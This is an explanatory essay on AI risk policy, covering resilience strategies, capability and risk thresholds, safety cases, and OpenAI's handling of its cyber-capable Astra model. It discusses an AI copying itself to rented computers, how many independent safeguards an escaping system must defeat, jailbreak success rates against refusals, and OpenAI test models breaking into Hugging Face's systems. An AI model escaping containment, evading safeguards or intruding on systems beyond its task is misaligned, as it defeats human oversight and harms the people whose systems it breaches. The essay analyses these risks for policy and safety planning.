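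Better cyberdefences and accident reports would be useful on either view. But Narayanan and Kapoor also reject nonproliferation, and that advice is less robust. If superintelligence arrives soon and is hard to control, a government that followed that advice would have let more people build dangerous systems. A government could also adopt their resilience measures without ruling out restrictions. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a 2026 list on the blog Noahpinion, supports some preparation despite the uncertainty. It also suggests how governments could slow AI development if that became necessary, starting by defining when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks.

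RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026) likewise recommends making resilience the central goal of AI policy, because leading experts disagree about how fast AI will progress and whether fast progress is desirable. It defines resilience broadly, as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. RAND argues that the "wait-and-see" approach, by contrast, has done nothing to strengthen society in the meantime.

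#### Riding out the race

A second RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), applies the idea to competition between states. Frelinger and Mueller think there is danger in the mere belief that the first country to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger says this belief makes countries behave unpredictably, because they are acting on expectations and fears about the future. A government that thinks it is about to lose permanently may consider attacking its rival's data centres while it still can.

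Frelinger and Mueller's strategy draws on the Cold War. In nuclear planning, a country "rides out" an attack if enough of its weapons survive for it to strike back. Submarines made this possible because an enemy couldn't find and destroy them all at once, so neither superpower could expect to win by striking first. Under the equivalent strategy for AI, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals produce them. A rival would then have less to gain from attacking, and the United States would have less reason to panic if it fell behind. Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

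Many Cold War strategists thought that protecting submarines made war less likely but that building missile defences made it more likely, because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to limit such defences. Spare data centres should worry a rival no more than submarines did, but the rival might see a system that could neutralise its weapons as preparation for an attack.

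In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Brian Jackson (2026) draws on Perrow's theory of normal accidents to argue that being well prepared for AI accidents, misuse and disruption could be a competitive advantage. He describes the competition as partly a marathon, in which countries accumulate the benefits of AI minus the harm from such events. Policymakers in a race often assume that safety measures slow them down, which Jackson disputes.

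### A system that could defeat every defence

The hardest case for resilience is a superintelligent AI trying to kill everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a deliberate attacker, unlike an asteroid, may be able to anticipate people's plans for survival and act against them. If the AI could overcome every response and find every survivor, *g* and *e* would both be 1, and the chance of extinction would equal *c*. Only prevention would then reduce that chance, and shelters or hospital backups would not. Liu and colleagues accept that vulnerability and exposure may hardly matter for a small group of overwhelming hazards.

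Cooke responds by asking how people became exposed. Nobody is at risk from a superintelligent AI today because nobody has built one, so something has to happen before anyone is exposed. For example, a company might skip a test to meet a deadline, a manager might ignore an engineer's warning, or a system might copy itself to rented computers because the rental firm didn't check who was paying. People can fix these ordinary weaknesses before any system becomes unstoppable, so on this view much of what looks like resilience is also prevention.

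How well this answer works depends on how the weak points are connected. Suppose a system faces five safeguards that fail independently, each with an even chance of stopping it. If it has to get past all five in a row, it has about a 3% chance of getting out. If each safeguard instead blocks a separate way out, the chance that at least one is open is about 97% (own arithmetic). Every repair helps a good deal when the safeguards are in a row, but when the routes are separate, a capable system needs only one that everyone forgot. The answer also assumes that people have time to learn from early failures, and there would be no early failures if a system went from harmless to unstoppable in a single step.

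Most concern about AI is about threats that could be stopped, rather than an unstoppable system. Criminals who attack hospitals need working passwords and unpatched software, and a terrorist with an AI-designed virus still needs a laboratory. Even people who worry about superintelligence usually worry about these threats too, but they may disagree about how the total risk divides between the two kinds. Suppose two people each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. The first attributes nine percentage points to an unstoppable system and one to chains of ordinary failures, and the second does the reverse. A programme that halves the risk from ordinary failures lowers the first person's total to 9.5% and the second person's to 5.5% (own arithmetic). The programme is therefore worth nine times as much to the second person, even though they agreed on the overall probability.

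### Dividing the budget

An organization can list ways to reduce vulnerability without estimating probabilities, but few can afford every measure. Suppose the hospital network has $10 million, enough for one of three measures. The table gives invented estimates of how many lives each would save in an earthquake or a cyberattack.

| Measure | Lives saved in an earthquake | Lives saved in a cyberattack |
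|---|---|---|
| Reinforce the buildings | 100 | 0 |
| Keep offline copies of records | 0 | 40 |
| Arrange to move patients to other hospitals | 35 | 35 |

If an earthquake is less than one-seventh as likely as a cyberattack, the offline records save the most lives on average. If it is more than about half as likely, reinforcing the buildings does. In between, the transfer arrangement does (own arithmetic). A measure that works against several hazards is therefore a good choice over a fairly wide range of probabilities, but not all of them.

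The hospital network only needs to know how likely the two events are relative to each other. That is easier to estimate than the probability of each, and geological records and reports of past attacks can give a rough answer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave the question of how to divide money between different risks to future research. A government choosing between preventing an unstoppable AI and protecting hospitals from ordinary criminals would find this much harder than the hospitals do, because it would have to compare something that has never happened with something that happens every year. It would need either the disputed forecasts or a decision rule that doesn't use them.

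## Capability thresholds and safety cases

AI developers have to decide whether to release a new model without knowing how likely it is to contribute to a catastrophe. Since 2023, several of the largest developers have handled this decision by naming dangerous abilities in advance, testing each new model for them, and promising stronger safeguards if it has them.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment has the form "if a model has ability X, safeguards Y must be in place", with a promise to delay training or release until they are (*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Ability X is a capability threshold, a kind of signpost that the paper's author, Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this approach, calls a tripwire.

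His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons:

1. *Threshold.* The model could advise someone well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that causes a catastrophe. This person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.
2. *Test.* The developer finds out whether the model is close to having this ability.
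3. *Safeguards.* If it is, even a determined user must reliably fail to get such advice, and terrorists must be very unlikely to be able to steal the model's weights. A "red team" of testers tries to get around the safeguards.
4. *Decision.* A developer that can't provide both safeguards doesn't release the model, or even store it. In practice, this probably means pausing training as the model nears the threshold.

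The ideal test of whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon would compare novices working with and without it, but nobody can run this trial because any participant who succeeded would have made a weapon. Researchers could use a harmless organism that is about as difficult to work with, but this is slow and expensive, so developers rely mostly on easier tests, such as questions about biology.

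An easy test is much better at showing that a model is safe than at showing that it is dangerous. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has reached a capability threshold. A model above the threshold would pass a biology exam 99% of the time, and a model below it would pass half the time. If the model fails, the tester's estimate drops to about 0.2%. If it passes, the estimate rises only to 18%, and the tester needs a harder test.

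A model that fails a test may still have the capability, because it may do better with different instructions or extra tools, so testers have to try hard to get its best performance. They also have to check that a model that passes hasn't memorised the answers. Karnofsky recommends leaving a margin by applying the safeguards when a model seems near the threshold.

People who disagree about AI can accept the same commitment without giving a probability of catastrophe. Someone who expects dangerous models soon will expect the developer to need strong safeguards soon, while a sceptic will expect it to run little more than some tests. The threshold still contains a probability, the 10% in the first step, but this is the chance that one kind of person succeeds with one model's help, and experiments can provide some evidence about it.

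### How much risk is acceptable

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold states how likely and severe a harm may be before it is unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples of risk thresholds from other industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

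Risk thresholds directly address the harm people care about. An AI model's abilities are only one source of risk, and Touzet and colleagues describe ability scores as an input to a risk model, not its result. The same hacking ability is more dangerous if many criminals have access to it and hospitals have no backups. A regulator could also use risk thresholds to hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard, such as a maximum number of expected deaths. A developer that sets its limit before assessing the risk can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

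But someone has to estimate the risk. If a government set a limit of 1% for existential catastrophe, the sceptical forecasters' median estimate of 0.1% would be well under it and the concerned group's 25% would be far over. A limit also gives developers a reason to produce low estimates.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator will accept up to $10 million a year in extra expected damage from AI-assisted attacks on hospitals. If 50 criminal groups each attack once a year and a successful attack does $20 million of damage, a model can raise each attack's chance of success by at most one percentage point without exceeding that limit. If trials show that a model scoring 60% on a hacking test raises the chance by that much, the developer could set its capability threshold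 at 50% to leave a margin.

If there were 500 groups instead of 50, the model could be allowed to raise their chance of success by only a tenth of a percentage point. The capability threshold is therefore no more reliable than the estimates behind it. The advantage is that the developer makes those estimates before it has a finished model to sell, and others can challenge them. Koessler and colleagues say risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them.

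Another criticism is that developers mostly ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, without considering how likely that harm is. This can make a capability threshold too strict, because criminals may not have access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

A third kind of threshold is based on the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk and places extra duties on their developers. Training computation is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to select models for closer examination.

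### When a developer can't rule out danger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical capability thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that before release, a model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide.

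OpenAI has applied these levels without waiting for proof. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, although it had no definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. That December, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company was assuming new models could pose a High risk. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

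Under this "cannot rule out" rule, stronger safeguards apply until tests show that a model isn't dangerous. Karnofsky thinks developers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous ability completely, so the rule, taken literally, would apply to every model. Developers therefore have to judge how much doubt is enough to require the stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's levels don't include a numerical threshold for this.

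#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 shows how such a decision works. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and work out how to exploit them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded or did |
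|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out the Critical level, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new safety requirements |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical, and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
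| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI had reached its conclusion only the night before it announced the first of these steps in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further evidence it then gathered. Astra scored perfectly on a test of exploiting known software flaws, but it may have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer.

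The threshold was not the only reason for the pause in training. In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both that incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, so OpenAI might have paused after the break-in even without a framework.

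The evidence for Astra's safeguards is harder to judge than the evidence for its abilities. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (own arithmetic). Real attempts aren't independent, but the refusal rate alone would not be enough to show that the safeguards are adequate. OpenAI also has other defences, including systems that detect misuse and limits on who can use the most advanced cyber abilities.

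OpenAI concluded that these measures together "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it hadn't said how small the risk had to be to meet that standard. When the current framework came out, one critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse would have to provide. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra went on sale as a Critical model with strengthened protections, less than four weeks after the first warning.

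### Safety cases

Writing out the reasoning can make such a judgement easier to check. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that a developer could make for a model's safety. The model might be unable to cause a catastrophe. If it is able to, outside controls might stop it, or it might be trustworthy enough not to try. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of AI advisers that had earned people's trust. Capability thresholds fit the first kind of argument, which no longer holds once a model crosses them.

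Suppose a developer wants to release a coding model, and claims that releasing it to the public for a year will not materially raise the chance of a major attack on a hospital. An invented outline of the case might look like this:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals can't get attack code from the model | Testers failed in all 300 attempts | Criminals may try more often, or use other methods |
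| Criminals can't steal the weights | A security firm spent two weeks trying and failed | A better-funded group could spend a year |
| Staff would notice misuse in time to stop it | They caught 19 of 20 planted examples | Real misuse may be harder to spot |

Even if the 300 failed attempts were typical of what criminals would try, they show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of attempts would succeed. At a success rate of 1%, a criminal who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting the code. The developer could respond by closing any account after three refused requests, which would cut the chance to about 3% per account. A reviewer might then ask how easily a criminal could open 50 accounts. The developer would have to find evidence on that, add another safeguard, or narrow the claim to users whose identity it had checked.

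The word "materially" also needs a definition. Researchers at Anthropic doubt that anyone can prove mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world, but say a safety case should ideally end with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Setting that limit would still require the developer to estimate the risk. Touzet and colleagues point out that a safety case can't replace a risk model, because the people who write it don't set out to cover every scenario or to estimate how likely and severe each harm is. They want risk models to supply evidence for safety cases.

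#### OpenAI's proposal for training

Developers usually discuss safety cases for releasing a model, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It said these would ideally be full safety cases, which it called "an aspirational north star".

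The guidelines cover training models to behave as intended, containing them and monitoring them. For example, a developer would keep tamper-proof records of an AI agent's actions and use an alarm that automatically pauses a dangerous run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover the use of a model after training, inside the company or by the public.

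A safety case for training is harder to write than one for release, because the finished model doesn't exist yet. The developer has to argue from earlier versions, which may lack abilities that the next one will have. OpenAI acknowledged that it is hard to be as rigorous as the aviation and nuclear industries, because new complexity emerges at each new level of ability.

By November, OpenAI said it had already introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. The company was also holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

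### Dangers without a threshold

A developer can set a threshold only for a danger that someone has thought of. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, included a process for finding "unknown unknowns", but such a process may not find them in time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that the company's tests before deployment had missed. Employees had been using a model that could work on a task for a long time, and its persistence gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and then restored limited use. This worked because the first failures were not disastrous.

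Developers also set no thresholds for some dangers they know about. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI will set a threshold for an ability only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the risk must be measurable. Less well understood abilities, such as a model copying itself without human help, go into a separate research category. This avoids thresholds that nobody could test, but dangers that are hard to measure can be as serious as those that are easy to measure.

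The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a separate threshold for persuasion, with the Critical level defined as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*), arguing that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that some of the response has to come from society but thought OpenAI should still track the ability.

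Karnofsky accepts that if-then commitments don't suit harms that build up through many small incidents, and that it may be better to notice and correct these as they happen. He also argues that some safeguards help against dangers nobody has listed. For example, strong protection for a model's weights is useful whatever a thief might do with them.

### Developers as their own judges

The company that sells a model usually chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Even an honest company can give itself the benefit of the doubt. At OpenAI, a committee of the non-profit foundation's board oversees the leaders' decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says this committee can, at least on paper, halt a release. The group called the Hugging Face break-in the most significant test yet of that arrangement, and said the trouble had begun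 two months earlier, during training.

There is also evidence that OpenAI's standards constrain its work. It delayed its largest training run, and it estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. But outsiders can't tell from this whether the delay was long enough. OpenAI promised to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test Astra, which would help show what the model can do but wouldn't settle who decides how much risk to accept. Karnofsky thinks the approach will eventually need qualified independent auditors and regulation, and Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds.

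### Rewriting the commitments

A company can also change its commitments. Anthropic's 2024 policy committed it to pausing training or release if it couldn't provide the required safeguards in time. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead and the world may be no safer.

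Karnofsky expected this problem and suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an "escape clause" that applies when a developer without such commitments is close to building a more capable model. OpenAI added a similar provision in 2025, saying it may change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025).

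The argument is reasonable for one company, but if every developer accepts it, each can cite the others as a reason to continue, and none has to stop. The clause also matters most when competition is close, which is when a commitment to pause would be most burdensome and most useful.

Developers change some commitments because they have learned more. Karnofsky described the early commitments as prototypes and expected many to look ill-conceived within a year or two. But it is hard to tell whether a change corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment that should have been kept. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines what people would have promised in 2020, such as pausing if AI systems appeared to deceive their developers. It argues that AI has now met most of the conditions people would have set, so companies should pause. A developer could reply that the 2020 thresholds would have been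 too low, since systems that crossed them have not caused a catastrophe. That may be right, but a developer could make the same argument about any threshold it has just crossed safely.

In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working on another version of its framework. OpenAI said it would bring the safeguards for training and release together.

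### What the law requires

If developers weaken their commitments mainly because of competition, a rule that binds every developer would remove much of the reason to do so. Two such rules already require some risk analysis, and neither requires developers to give a numerical probability of catastrophe.

The EU's AI Act requires measures against systemic risk to take account of its severity and probability. Developers can show that they comply by following the Act's Code of Practice, which calls for modelling and estimating these risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define those methods and that experts disagree on what they are. A developer may also express its estimate in words, such as "moderate".

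California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the AI news site TensorFeed, the law's obligations depend partly on whether a developer has more than $500 million in revenue. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, including any thresholds they use. The law defines the harm as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It sets no number for likelihood, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Two companies could therefore comply while disagreeing widely about how likely a disaster must be to count as a catastrophic risk.

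OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit both sets of rules. Assessments under that framework cover released models. They cover unreleased models only in some cases, when the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. The company says its Preparedness Framework goes further than the law requires.

In September, OpenAI called for stricter law in the United States, with mandatory national safety requirements that depend on what a model can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, as InfoCom reported on 1 December (*Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before a model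 passed each limit, and the limits could change as safety techniques improved.

The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Perplexity has the same weakness as other measures of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that it is also hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.
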